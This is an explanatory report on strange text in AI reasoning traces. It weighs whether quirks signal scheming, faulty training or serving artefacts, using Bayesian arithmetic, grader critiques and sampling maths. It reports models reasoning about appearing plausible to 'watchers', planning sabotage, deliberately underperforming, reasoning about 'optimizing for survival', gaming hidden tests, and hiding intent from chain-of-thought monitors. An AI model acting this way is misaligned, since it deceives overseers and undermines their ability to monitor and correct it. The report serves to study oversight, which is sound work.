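# Odd text in AI reasoning traces: harmless shorthand or a sign that training went wrong?

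## Odd reasoning text and the two ways of misreading it

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. Much of a trace reads like a student's rough notes, in which the model restates the problem, does some arithmetic, checks it and makes corrections, but some of it is stranger. During tests for scheming that OpenAI ran with the safety organisation Apollo Research, OpenAI's model o3 wrote "But we may produce disclaim disclaim vantage" in its trace. This report uses "quirk" for any feature of a trace that a careful human writer would not produce, without assuming a cause.

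Odd text matters because developers use reasoning traces as a safety check. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a second AI system can read a model's trace and flag signs of intended misbehaviour before the model acts. This only works if the reader, human or machine, can tell whether odd text means anything and, if so, what.

### How a model comes to write a trace

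Language models handle text as tokens, each a short piece such as a word or part of a word. The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, "mat" gets a high probability after "The cat sat on the". The software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A trace of five thousand tokens takes five thousand such draws, and the final answer is produced the same way. An unlucky draw stays in the text, and every later draw depends on it.

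The trace also works as memory. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, which can do only a limited number of computing steps in sequence for each token. Korbak and colleagues explain that a long enough chain of steps therefore has to pass through the written trace. This means that on hard tasks the trace holds something the model uses, but people may not be able to understand it. The researchers expect readable text mainly because models first learn from huge amounts of human writing and tend to keep its habits.

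Later training can preserve or erode those habits. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model example problems with traces and answers, and training raises the probability of each token in the examples. This directly shapes the wording of the trace, so the model ends up writing roughly as its examples do.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works differently. The model writes its own attempts at a problem and a program checks the final answer, for instance by comparing a number or running some code. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. In the simplest version the program ignores the trace altogether. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, put this in symbols. If x is the problem, z a trace and y the correct answer, the model's chance of success is

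P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) · P(y | x, z), summed over all possible traces z.

The reward depends only on how often a trace leads to the right answer, so a trace in plain English and a string of symbols earn the same reward if they lead to it equally often. Sullivan and Koller define drift as, roughly, how badly the model would predict what a person would have written. They prove that this kind of reinforcement learning sets no upper limit on drift. Fine-tuning does set one, because it keeps pulling the model towards a fixed body of text.

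The proof shows that training allows a model to drift, not that it will. Sullivan and Koller also trained three small models on school mathematics. For two of them, other models were less able to follow the traces after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning. The third could already solve many of the problems, and its traces showed almost no difference.

Developers usually combine fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek left out fine-tuning when it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the model received rewards based on fixed rules about correct answers and format. It reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how, for the successor, the company first collected thousands of examples of conversational reasoning and then applied reinforcement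 learning that also took account of language consistency.

### Kinds of quirk

Clipped shorthand is the mildest kind of odd text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5 includes part of a trace from a card puzzle, with entries such as "[K♣→t2]-[2♣→cell]". A card player can probably read this as moving the king of clubs to the second column and the two of clubs to a free cell. Other parts of the trace are nearly unreadable, with rows of skull emojis and a long "AAARGH".

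It also contains the German curse "verdammt", a small case of mixed languages. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese on a larger scale. Bilingual people switch languages too, so Sullivan and Koller are unsure how far such mixing counts as drift.

The most noticeable feature of "disclaim disclaim vantage" is its repetition. In *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2025) quotes another trace from the same tests in which "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" recur more than ten times. The trace continues with "Ok I'm going insane", a line about stepping back, and fairly normal reasoning about what to answer.

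Gibberish has no recoverable meaning, even word by word. When METR, an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5, one trace included the line "Ear illusions." among stray quotation marks, shortly before an ordinary remark about the final steps of some code.

Ordinary words used in new senses are the hardest to spot because the sentences are still grammatical. One o3 trace includes "But we also want to appear plausible to watchers", where "watchers" seems to mean people who might check the model's work. In a March 2026 post, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI tracked the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" across successive checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. The words became more frequent and increasingly referred to graders or overseers outside the scenario described in the task. Finding these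 words took extensive reading by hand.

OpenAI classes "disclaim" and "illusions" differently, as words that sometimes appear in degenerate reasoning. But both kinds of word can appear in the same passage. The passage with "disclaim disclaim vantage" continues with "Provide disclaim disclaim watchers", where "watchers" has a fairly well-supported meaning but the words around it may have none.

### Two opposite errors

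Over-reading is treating a quirk as evidence of scheming or concealment when it is weak evidence or none. Scheming here means covertly pursuing goals that the developer or user did not intend. The o3 line is easy to over-read because the test was about scheming, and "disclaim" suggests a denial and "vantage" a lookout post. A reader can infer a secret plan from these dictionary meanings, but that inference requires evidence that o3 uses the words in those senses. Its repeating them ten times in a row suggests that it doesn't.

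Under-reading is dismissing a quirk as harmless efficiency when it reflects a real fault. Writing "disclaim" twice takes more space than writing it once, and we would need to know whether the line means anything before calling it an efficient private notation for compressed thought.

Both misreadings assume that strange text is dense with meaning. The newsletter writer Alberto satirized both in a 2026 piece about a leaked trace from Claude Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5. The narrator is certain that AI systems are talking to each other in a made-up code, while the experts he scorns reply that it is "just a training artifact" and an efficient way to think, and neither side checks its claim.

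### Three questions that both errors run together

Readers can ask three questions about odd reasoning text: whether it is hard to read, whether it contributes to the answer, and whether anything is hidden. Answering yes to one does not settle the other two.

Legibility is how easily a human or a monitoring model can follow a trace, and researchers measure it in different ways. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) contrasts earlier work that tested whether weak checkers could reject bad responses with work that tested whether a person could follow the text, using an AI judge in place of the person. It also points out that a trace can be coherent line by line and still skip a vital step that only a stronger model could fill in. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores legibility separately from coverage, which is roughly whether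 the trace contains the reasoning a reader would need to reach the answer.

A readable step in a reasoning trace may have no effect on the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, cut traces into steps, had the model continue many times from each point, and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice raised the possibility that it had made a mistake. The first time, it questioned the problem setup, and its chance of reaching that answer did not change. The second time, it questioned the coordinates of a single point and found a sign error, and the chance rose from about 52% to about 94%. The two steps look alike, and AI judges were poor at identifying which steps mattered. However, when a step doesn't change the chance, it can mean either that the step was empty or that the model would have reached the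 answer by another route.

Unreadable text may still help a model. Sullivan and Koller cite earlier experiments in which removing the illegible parts of otherwise valid traces lowered performance considerably. They conclude that the model could use text that people could not. But performance may have dropped only because a trace with missing pieces is unfamiliar input. The strangeness of "disclaim disclaim vantage" does not settle whether it helped o3.

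The card puzzle trace is about as illegible as any published, yet a card puzzle gives a model little reason to hide its reasoning. Anthropic ran an automated review of several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Mythos 5 and found little sign of deception. The most notable finding was illegible reasoning in a few training environments. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 writes denser traces than earlier models but was generally worse than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, at hiding its intentions from a monitor that reads the traces. If hard-to-read text were mainly a disguise, one would expect Mythos 5 to be better at this.

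Clean text, meanwhile, can leave out important reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn that a model may do the incriminating reasoning in its internal activations, the numbers it computes to produce each token, while writing a trace that looks benign. Anthropic has already found a milder version of this in Mythos 5, whose activations showed that it occasionally reasoned about being graded but almost never put this into words. The practical problem, as a Science News headline puts it, is that "Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch" (Brodsky, 2026).

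The o3 trace about "watchers" shows how easy it is to confuse the questions. Just before that word, the trace contains the phrase "we can sabotage in more direct way". That phrase is in nearly plain English and is clear evidence that something is wrong, to which the odd noun adds only a little.

### What could produce odd text

Seven explanations cover most of what researchers have proposed:

- A serving artefact comes from how someone runs the model (the host, the sampling settings, reduced numerical precision) and not from what the model learned.
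- Shorthand is clipped or abbreviated text that a reader can still expand into ordinary language.
- Semantic drift is gradual change during training in what a model uses a word to mean, as with "watchers".
- Leftover tokens, also called vestigial, are tokens that training reinforced because they appeared in rewarded traces, although their content does no work. 1a3orn compares them to the red socks an athlete happened to wear on a winning day and now wears to every big game.
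- Distillation, which means training one model on another's text, can pass on a habit whose cause lies in the older model.
- A training fault is something undesirable that training taught or caused, such as exploiting the grader, learned concealment or unstable optimisation.
- Deliberate concealment is obscure writing that serves to keep readers from following the reasoning. 1a3orn lists it for completeness but sees no easy way for it to arise, so long as developers do not adjust the model according to what its traces contain.

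1a3orn also suggests that filler might help a model get unstuck, much as a walk helps a person, or that two learned habits might interfere with each other and produce nonsense.

Several of these explanations can be true of the same text. 1a3orn thinks it conceivable that a repeated word starts as an accident that training happens to reward, later survives because the pause helps the model move on, and eventually takes on a real function in the reasoning. The categories also overlap by definition. Concealment learned in training is also a training fault, and an inherited habit may have begun as any of the others. It may therefore be a mistake to start by asking which single explanation is right for "disclaim disclaim vantage".

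Mistaking a training fault for scheming, or the reverse, is the most serious confusion, because training faults are a far wider category. During training, Mythos 5 sometimes chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would detect, instead of doing the task as specified. Anthropic had seen the same behavior in earlier models. It is clearly a fault, but it is not enough evidence to show a covert goal.

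Some faults involve no strategy. OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins often in their answers, and mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports OpenAI's explanation that a reward signal for the chatbot's optional "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured creature metaphors. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but two-thirds of the goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. A reader would have been wrong to take "goblin" for a code word or for harmless style. The goblins appeared in answers and not in traces, but odd text in traces can be misread in the same two ways. OpenAI removed the faulty signal, but it had already begun training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause, and that model had the habit too.

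## What an odd trace proves, given how common odd traces are

How much a line like "disclaim disclaim vantage" should worry someone depends partly on how often such text appears when nothing is wrong and how common the suspected problem is. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability for revising a belief using evidence, combines these factors.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. If 10 traces out of 10,000 involve scheming, the odds that a given trace does are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. New evidence multiplies the odds:

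odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the observation is under one explanation than under another. If S means that a trace involves scheming and O means that it contains odd text, the full version is

P(S | O) / P(not S | O) = P(S) / P(not S) × P(O | S) / P(O | not S)

where P(O | S) is the probability of odd text given scheming.

In an example with invented numbers, 10 out of 10,000 traces involve scheming. Odd text appears in 30% of those 10 and in 20% of the other 9,990, which makes 3 odd traces with scheming and 1,998 without. A randomly chosen odd trace therefore has a 3 in 2,001 chance of involving scheming, or about 0.15%. The likelihood ratio is 30/20, or 1.5, so odd text raises the odds of scheming from 1:999 to 1.5:999.

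Odd text raises the probability of scheming by half, from 0.1% to 0.15%, which is still very low. This probability is the share of odd traces that involve scheming, and it is easy to confuse with the share of scheming traces that are odd, which is 30%.

A sign that was 100 times as likely under scheming would be much stronger evidence. If it appeared in 30% of the scheming traces and 0.3% of the rest, it would flag 3 scheming traces and about 30 others, so a flagged trace would have about a 9% chance of involving scheming. Plain statements of intent are better candidates for such a sign than strange words are. The system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, a coding model from February 2026, describes tests by Apollo Research in which the model sometimes underperformed on purpose and reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding limits on its deployment. Phrases like that are ordinary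 English and have few innocent uses, though nobody has published a likelihood ratio for them.

The starting figure of 0.1% is also invented, and the right figure depends on where the trace comes from. It may be lower in ordinary use, since even metagaming (reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen beyond what the task describes) appeared in only about 0.01% of the internal coding conversations that OpenAI sampled. It can be far higher in a test built to provoke scheming. If 30% of the traces in such a test involved scheming, the same odd text would raise the probability from 30% to 39%, so most of it would come from the choice of test.

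Ten odd words in one trace should count as fewer than ten pieces of evidence. Multiplying the odds of scheming by 1.5 for each word would raise its probability from 0.1% to more than 5%, but that is valid only if the words are independent. Once a model is stuck in a loop, one "disclaim" makes the next very likely, so the tenth adds almost nothing. 1a3orn makes a similar point about whole models, arguing that OpenAI probably built its GPT-5 models partly on o3's traces, so counting each model's oddities separately counts the same evidence twice.

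### The same text as evidence of a fault

The result is very different if the question is whether training went wrong. Suppose, again for illustration, that 20% of training runs have a fault, and that a trace from a faulty run is three times as likely to contain odd text as a trace from a sound one. The odds of a fault start at 1 to 4. One odd trace, picked at random from a run of unknown quality, raises them to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%.

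Most of the difference between 0.15% and 43% comes from how common the two problems were at the start. Swapping the likelihood ratios shows this:

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Likelihood ratio | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trace involves scheming | 0.1% | 1.5 | 0.15% |
| The trace involves scheming | 0.1% | 3 | 0.3% |
| The trace involves scheming | 0.1% | 100 | 9% |
| The training run has a fault | 20% | 1.5 | 27% |
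| The training run has a fault | 20% | 3 | 43% |

So the same text can be fair evidence of a fault in training even if it is poor evidence of scheming. Someone who says "this is probably nothing" because they correctly doubt that the model is scheming may still be badly wrong about the training run.

Scheming in this example is a property of one trace, while a fault affects a whole run and may show up in thousands of traces. A fault is therefore easier to investigate, because a developer can draw more traces from the same run.

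No one has measured the factor of three. Measuring it would take many training runs already sorted into faulty and sound, and developers publish details of very few. There is some reason to expect a factor above one. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes small models trained on mathematics under different settings. Several settings, especially those that made the model's choice of tokens more random during training, produced nonsense tokens alongside high accuracy. Some of the same tokens appeared in different answers and even different runs. The traces usually still contained a little readable reasoning that solved the problem, so the researchers doubted that the models had learned to reason in code. Mathematics problems offer little to scheme about, but the odd text still carried information about the training settings. It is less clear that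 those settings were faulty, since accuracy was high.

### What researchers have counted

The examples above need the share of traces that contain odd text. Published figures mostly measure something else.

The researchers who ran the scheming tests on o3 compared its vocabulary with web text from around 2017. "Overshadow" appeared at up to 60,000 times its rate on the web. The ratio can be this large because the word is rare on the web. If a word occurs once in ten million words of web text, 60,000 times that rate is six times in a thousand words. That is frequent enough to rule out a few unusual transcripts as the source of o3's odd vocabulary.

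OpenAI counted how often words appeared per thousand tokens. In five scheming tests, a version of o3 from before its safety training wrote "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, more often than "OpenAI". In the test where "Redwood" was most frequent, it appeared about 0.35 times per thousand tokens, or nearly twice in a trace of five thousand.

OpenAI reports that, in Apollo's count, tokens in non-Latin scripts, such as Chinese characters, made up 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. Counting scripts misses some language mixing, since a German word like "verdammt" uses the Latin alphabet. It also includes text with a clear meaning. Apollo found that the foreign words often made sense in context as substitutes for English ones.

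In a trace of five thousand tokens, 0.55% is about 27 tokens, while GPT-5's rate gives less than one. These are averages, so they don't show how many traces were affected. If all the foreign text were in one trace out of every twenty, that trace would contain about 550 foreign tokens and the other nineteen would contain none. Some clustering is likely, because Apollo saw more foreign words when the model's reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. A burst of Chinese in this model's trace is therefore some evidence that its reasoning is stuck.

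Non-Latin text seems to be much weaker evidence of scheming. GPT-5.3-Codex produced it at about 34 times the rate of GPT-5, yet Apollo found similarly low rates of covert deception in both models. GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotage when researchers told it to sabotage something, but that reflects ability rather than a tendency to scheme. The two models differ in many ways, and comparing them can't show whether non-Latin text and deception occur in the same traces. Still, if non-Latin text were a good sign of scheming, such a large increase should probably have come with more deception.

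### Why the o3 comparison pushes the likelihood ratio below one

o3's strange words were more frequent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than in the tests for scheming. A question about chemistry gives a model little to scheme about, whereas the tests put it in situations where it might gain by deceiving someone. If odd words went along with scheming, they should have been more frequent in the tests.

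The likelihood ratio is the probability of odd text under scheming divided by its probability otherwise. A rough substitute is the frequency of odd text in the scheming tests divided by its frequency on the science questions. That fraction is below one, so seeing odd text lowers the odds of scheming. With invented figures of 30% for the tests and 40% for the science questions, the ratio would be 0.75, and an initial 0.1% chance of scheming would fall to 0.075%. On this estimate, finding "overshadow" in a trace of unknown origin would be a slight reason to think that the trace did not involve scheming.

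The substitute is imperfect because it compares kinds of task, while the rule requires comparing traces with scheming to traces without it. Many traces from the scheming tests may be honest, so the odd words could be concentrated in the dishonest ones and still be less frequent across those tests than on the science questions. For someone who already knows that a trace came from a scheming test, the relevant comparison is between dishonest and honest traces within that test.

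Difficulty may explain part of the gap. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jozdien, 2025) evaluated 14 models and found that their traces became less legible on harder questions. GPQA is hard, so traces on it may contain strange wording for reasons unrelated to honesty. A fairer comparison would use honest and dishonest traces from tasks of similar difficulty.

The o3 comparison also assumes that the science traces are free of scheming. "Watchers", a word o3 came to use for graders and overseers, is frequent there too, and few full transcripts are public. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the ratio's direction than of its size, but it makes a ratio of 100 for words like "overshadow" very hard to defend.

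Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) found in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* that models learn to reason in a hidden code far less easily than they learn to send hidden messages. This is some evidence against the suspicion that the strange words carry reasoning in a secret code.

### The dispute over cherry-picked transcripts

These calculations all assume that the reader sees a trace picked more or less at random. In an online discussion in 2026, 1a3orn doubted this. OpenAI does not show the public its models' full traces, and 1a3orn guessed that the published ones were extremely selected for weirdness, perhaps at a rate of one in a thousand, and so was reluctant to treat o3 as a guide to what future training would produce.

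Selection of that kind can remove most of an example's value as evidence. Suppose odd text appears in 1% of one model's traces and 0.1% of another's. A randomly chosen trace is ten times as likely to be odd if it comes from the first model. Now suppose someone reads a thousand traces from one of the models and publishes the strangest. A thousand traces from the first model will almost certainly include an odd one, and a thousand from the second will include one 63% of the time. The likelihood ratio drops from 10 to about 1.6, although the published trace looks the same.

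Another participant cited the counts from the o3 tests, including the figure for "overshadow", and said they were too high for the odd traces to be one-in-a-thousand picks. 1a3orn agreed that the odd words were very common, but still objected that the transcripts people read are selected and come mostly from scenarios about deception and oversight. 1a3orn suggested that "overshadow" might look much more like boring filler if it were scattered through a school mathematics problem.

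Bronson Schoen, a researcher at Apollo Research, had worked on the o3 tests and, with Nitishinskaya, traced the changing use of "watchers" for OpenAI in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). Schoen rejected the charge of cherry-picking, saying that the o3 study had given statistics and had almost always printed randomly chosen examples next to any that the researchers had picked. As for mathematics problems, the study had given rates for GPQA, which tests ability and not alignment, and the odd words were more frequent there.

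Schoen is right about frequency, because counts over whole sets of transcripts don't depend on which ones someone chose to print. But the GPQA figure supports 1a3orn's remaining objection, which is about what the words seem to mean. Words that are even more common in answers to science questions are less likely to be about deception, however sinister they look in a transcript where the model is deciding whether to lie. School mathematics is much easier than GPQA, so the rate there could be different.

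The two also disagreed about what a clean trace shows. Schoen thinks that reinforcement learning makes a model's wording drift unless the developer does something to prevent it. When newer OpenAI models wrote more ordinary English, Schoen suspected that the company had trained the traces to read that way. Another critic objected that no observation could count against this view, because illegible traces would be taken as support for it and legible ones as a sign that somebody had taken countermeasures.

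The general form of this objection follows from Bayes' rule. If odd text raises the probability of a fault, a clean trace must lower it. Suppose 60% of traces from faulty runs are odd, compared with 20% from sound runs, the same factor of three used earlier. Then 40% of traces from faulty runs are clean, compared with 80% from sound runs, so a clean trace has a likelihood ratio of one half and lowers the probability of a fault from 20% to 11%. Schoen's best reply was to point to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developer had described both its training and its poor readability before adding any remedy. When outsiders don't know how a company trained a model, they can't learn much from a clean trace about what happens by default.

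Even a complete and randomly chosen transcript may not show why a model acted as it did. In the discussion under *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, one of its authors wrote that a trace is often compatible with many mutually exclusive stories about the model's reasons, and compared picking one to reading tea leaves. If a trace is equally probable under two stories, it is not evidence for one over the other, however long or detailed it is.

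### When a grading model decides what is illegible

Researchers often use another language model to grade reasoning traces, because nobody can read hundreds of thousands of them. The grader receives a trace with written instructions and returns a score. The reported rate of "illegible reasoning" depends on how those instructions define it, and the definition varies between studies. The grader in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* judges whether a human could follow the reasoning. Jozdien's grader looked for text without meaning. *CLORE* (2026), which presents a method for making reasoning more efficient, has its grader report the percentage of a response that is illegible or irrelevant to the task. This measure counts corrupted text and digressions together, so two clear paragraphs about the wrong theorem would score badly.

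Dense text is the main source of inflated illegibility scores. A trace full of abbreviations, dropped verbs and unexplained symbols is hard to read, so a grader can easily give it a middling score even though a patient expert could expand every line. If the researcher then counts every trace that scores above some threshold as illegible, the total includes readable traces.

Jozdien said that some researchers who looked at the results of his study had found inflated illegibility scores for reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. Jozdien considered this a smaller problem than the scores changing with the company hosting the model. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist repeated the test on DeepSeek-R1 with a different host and the same kind of grader. A third of the traces still scored 3 or more for illegibility, so a threshold of 3 would have counted them all as illegible.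 nostalgebraist looked them over and found none that was illegible in any meaningful sense.

An invented example shows how such errors distort the evidence. Suppose that out of every thousand traces, a sound training run produces 20 with real gibberish and a faulty run produces 100. Gibberish is then five times as likely in the faulty run, a likelihood ratio of 5. Now suppose a grader catches all the gibberish but also marks 100 dense, readable traces from each run as illegible. The reported rate rises from 2% to 12% for the sound run and from 10% to 20% for the faulty one, and the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.7. The grader's errors can therefore make gibberish seem more common than it is while making real gibberish look like weaker evidence of a fault.

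*What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes further problems with model graders and failed attempts to reproduce o3's kind of illegibility in models that anyone can download. Different grading models did not agree well in their scores, which may have been affected by Chinese characters even where these made sense in context. In Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ, less legible traces seemed at first to lead to more correct answers. That effect disappeared once the author accounted for trace length, so at least some of it was probably due to longer reasoning.

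Researchers can reduce some of these errors. *CLORE* averages the scores of three graders from different companies, which helps if one of them is unusually harsh, but not if all three make the same mistake because they are following the same instructions. To find shared mistakes, people have to read a random sample of the traces the graders marked and separate those that are merely hard to read from those with no recoverable meaning. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes the scores as useful for a first pass but possibly too imprecise to settle whether illegible text helps a model reach its answer.

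### When to investigate

A low probability is not always a reason to do nothing. If p is the probability of a fault, L is the cost of missing it and C is the cost of checking, then a check is worth making when

p × L > C

This assumes that the check would find the fault if there was one. If it would find the fault only half the time, the left side should be halved.

Suppose a developer can repeat part of a training run for $1 million, and an undetected fault would cost $3 million. The expected loss from doing nothing is $600,000 at the initial 20% chance of a fault, so repeating the work isn't worth it. If an odd trace raises the chance to 43%, the expected loss rises to about $1.3 million, and repeating the work becomes worthwhile. A cheaper check, such as reading fifty more traces from the run, would have been worthwhile even before anyone saw odd text.

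For scheming, the odd text changes the decision much less often. At a probability of 0.15%, a check is worthwhile if missing the scheming would be more than about 670 times as bad as the burden of checking. At the original 0.1%, the threshold is 1,000 times. The odd text makes a difference only when the ratio lies between those thresholds. If undetected scheming would be more than 1,000 times as bad, the developer should check every trace, including the ones in perfect English, as long as the burden of each check stays low enough.

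## Oddities produced by tokenizers, sampling and model hosting

Some odd text comes from the software and hardware used to run a model, rather than from scheming or faulty training. The software has to run the model's calculations, sample each token and join the tokens into text, and a mistake at any of these steps can produce nonsense. That nonsense isn't evidence about training, whichever theory of training is right. Checking this explanation only requires running the same model again, not retraining it.

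### Splitting text and joining it up again

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens. Most tokenizers start from single bytes, the units in which computers store text, and repeatedly merge the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a sample of writing. For example, "t" and "h" become "th", which then joins with "e" to make "the". The merging stops when the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, which for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models is about 128,000 tokens.

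An English letter takes one byte, but a Chinese character usually takes three and most emojis take four. Common characters get their own token, but the tokenizer may split a rarer one into two or three tokens, none of which means anything alone. If the model generates the first token and then something other than the second, the bytes don't form a valid character, and the screen shows a replacement symbol, often a question mark in a black diamond. The same symbol can appear without a mistake by the model if the host's software converts each token to text separately instead of waiting for the whole character.

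Tokenizers also create some tokens that the model is barely trained on. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) explains that developers typically build the tokenizer separately from the model, using a smaller set of text. A string can be common enough in that text to get its own token but rarely or never appear in the model's training data. The title alludes to "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that had its own token in GPT-2 and GPT-3. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, which training adjusts when the token appears. If the token never appears, the numbers stay close to meaningless, and the model may respond to it with garbled or invented text.

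Researchers call these glitch tokens, and a simple way to find them is to ask a model to repeat a token. Willison's *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* gives the example of " Nameeee", which DeepSeek's models mistook for an emoji or even a mathematical expression. A trace in which the model tries to interpret an emoji nobody typed would look very strange to a reader who didn't know about glitch tokens.

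The number of glitch tokens depends partly on how the tokenizer's vocabulary is built, which happens before the model is trained. *MUTANT* (2025) compares two versions of a small Llama model whose tokenizers shared the first 90% of their vocabulary. For the last 10%, one tokenizer added more word fragments and the other added multi-word phrases. To find tokens that had received too little training, the researchers added dummy tokens that never occurred in the training data and looked for real tokens with similar numerical representations. The model whose tokenizer included phrases had far fewer. Which tokens glitch also depends on the model. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the Llama 2 models' lists of glitch tokens overlap by only about a third, even though the models use the same tokenizer, so a list made for one model is a poor guide to another.

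Glitch tokens mostly cause trouble when they appear in a prompt. Training lowers the probability of any token that never comes next in the training text, so a model should almost never write a glitch token unless a later step goes wrong. Glitch tokens are also a poor explanation for "disclaim disclaim vantage" because it is made up of ordinary English words.

### Temperature and stray tokens

At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. Software converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax formula:

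p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. Whoever runs the model can choose T. Raising it shrinks the differences between logits and gives unlikely tokens a larger share of the probability, while lowering it concentrates the probability on the most likely token.

Suppose that one sensible token leads 50,000 others by 18 logits each. The others together have a probability of

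50,000 × e^(−18/T) / (1 + 50,000 × e^(−18/T))

| Temperature | Combined share of the unlikely tokens | Expected strays in 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.0000005% | about 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.08% | about 8 |
| 1.2 | 1.5% | about 150 |

At a temperature of 1, each unlikely token has a chance of about one in 66 million, so these tokens matter only because there are so many of them. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 makes stray tokens about twenty times as common in the output. In real distributions, unlike this one, several next words are often reasonable, but there is also a long tail of unlikely tokens.

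Longer outputs are more likely to contain a stray token. At a temperature of 1, a 500-token answer has about a 32% chance of containing one, while a 10,000-token trace almost certainly contains one.

### How one stray token can derail a trace

A stray token may make the text unlike anything in training, and the most likely next token may then have a smaller lead. In the example, a fall in the lead from 18 logits to 15 has the same effect as raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2. If the lead falls to 12, almost a quarter of all draws are strays, and each makes the text stranger still. With the same lead of 12 at a temperature of 0.6, only about one draw in 10,000 would be a stray.

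*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, by Arun Jose (who posts as Jozdien), includes excerpts from R1's work on a chemistry question that look like this kind of collapse. One has a composer's name in an otherwise sensible clause, "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2". A less legible one includes "sending guilty ethan Benzyne". The worst begins "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one". Jose also found that traces were usually very legible at the beginning and much less so later. Compounding errors would produce that pattern, but a model that had learned to write badly in long traces might produce it too.

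A model can recover from a stray token. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which describes faults in the company's own hosting, notes that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. This is partly why the company's tests missed the faults.

Many hosts add a cut-off called top-p to exclude stray tokens. The software keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches p, and discards the rest. With p set to 0.95, the most likely token in the example reaches the threshold alone at all three temperatures, so no strays get through. A looser cut-off may exclude far fewer strays. At a temperature of 1.2, the most likely token has a probability of 98.5%, so a top-p of 0.999 keeps most of the remaining 1.5% and lets through about 140 strays in 10,000 tokens.

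Top-p is also better at preventing a collapse than at ending one. Once the favourite token's lead has fallen to 12 logits, it has about 76% of the probability at a temperature of 1. The software then has to admit thousands of unlikely tokens to reach 95%, and about a fifth of the draws are still strays.

### The right settings differ between models

The model card for *DeepSeek-R1* recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7, preferably 0.6, to prevent "endless repetitions or incoherent outputs". DeepSeek tested the model at 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95, and its *generation_config.json*, a settings file that comes with the model, uses the same values as defaults. The range probably has a lower limit because a model that nearly always picks the most likely token can get stuck in a loop.

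The *DeepSeek-R1* paper reports a temperature of 1 in the first stage of reinforcement learning and 0.7 in the second, where higher temperatures led to incoherent text. R1 can therefore be expected to produce some gibberish at a temperature of 1. Jose recalled that illegible traces were less common at a low temperature.

Suitable sampling settings vary by model. DeepSeek recommends a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 1, which means no cut-off, for its newer V4 Pro, according to Together AI, a company that hosts models. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, enforces a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95 when its models reason. It introduced this rule after users reported strange benchmark scores. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of those reports to wrong sampling settings.

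This makes serving artefacts harder to separate from the results of training. A model that stays coherent at a temperature of 1 with no cut-off must assign very little probability to the tail of unlikely tokens, and training determines how much. Gibberish from R1 at that temperature would be a serving artefact, because the developer had warned against the setting, but it would also show that R1's tail was heavier than V4 Pro's. Neither suggests that R1 was hiding anything.

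Stray draws don't explain o3's vocabulary well. In the worked example, each stray draw has a one in 50,000 chance of being "disclaim", so stray draws would almost never produce the same word twice in a short passage, let alone ten times. For "disclaim" to recur that often, the model must have given it a high probability. An unlucky draw could have started the loop, but o3 used the same few words in many transcripts, which suggests it learned to use them.

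### Rounding errors and bugs on the host

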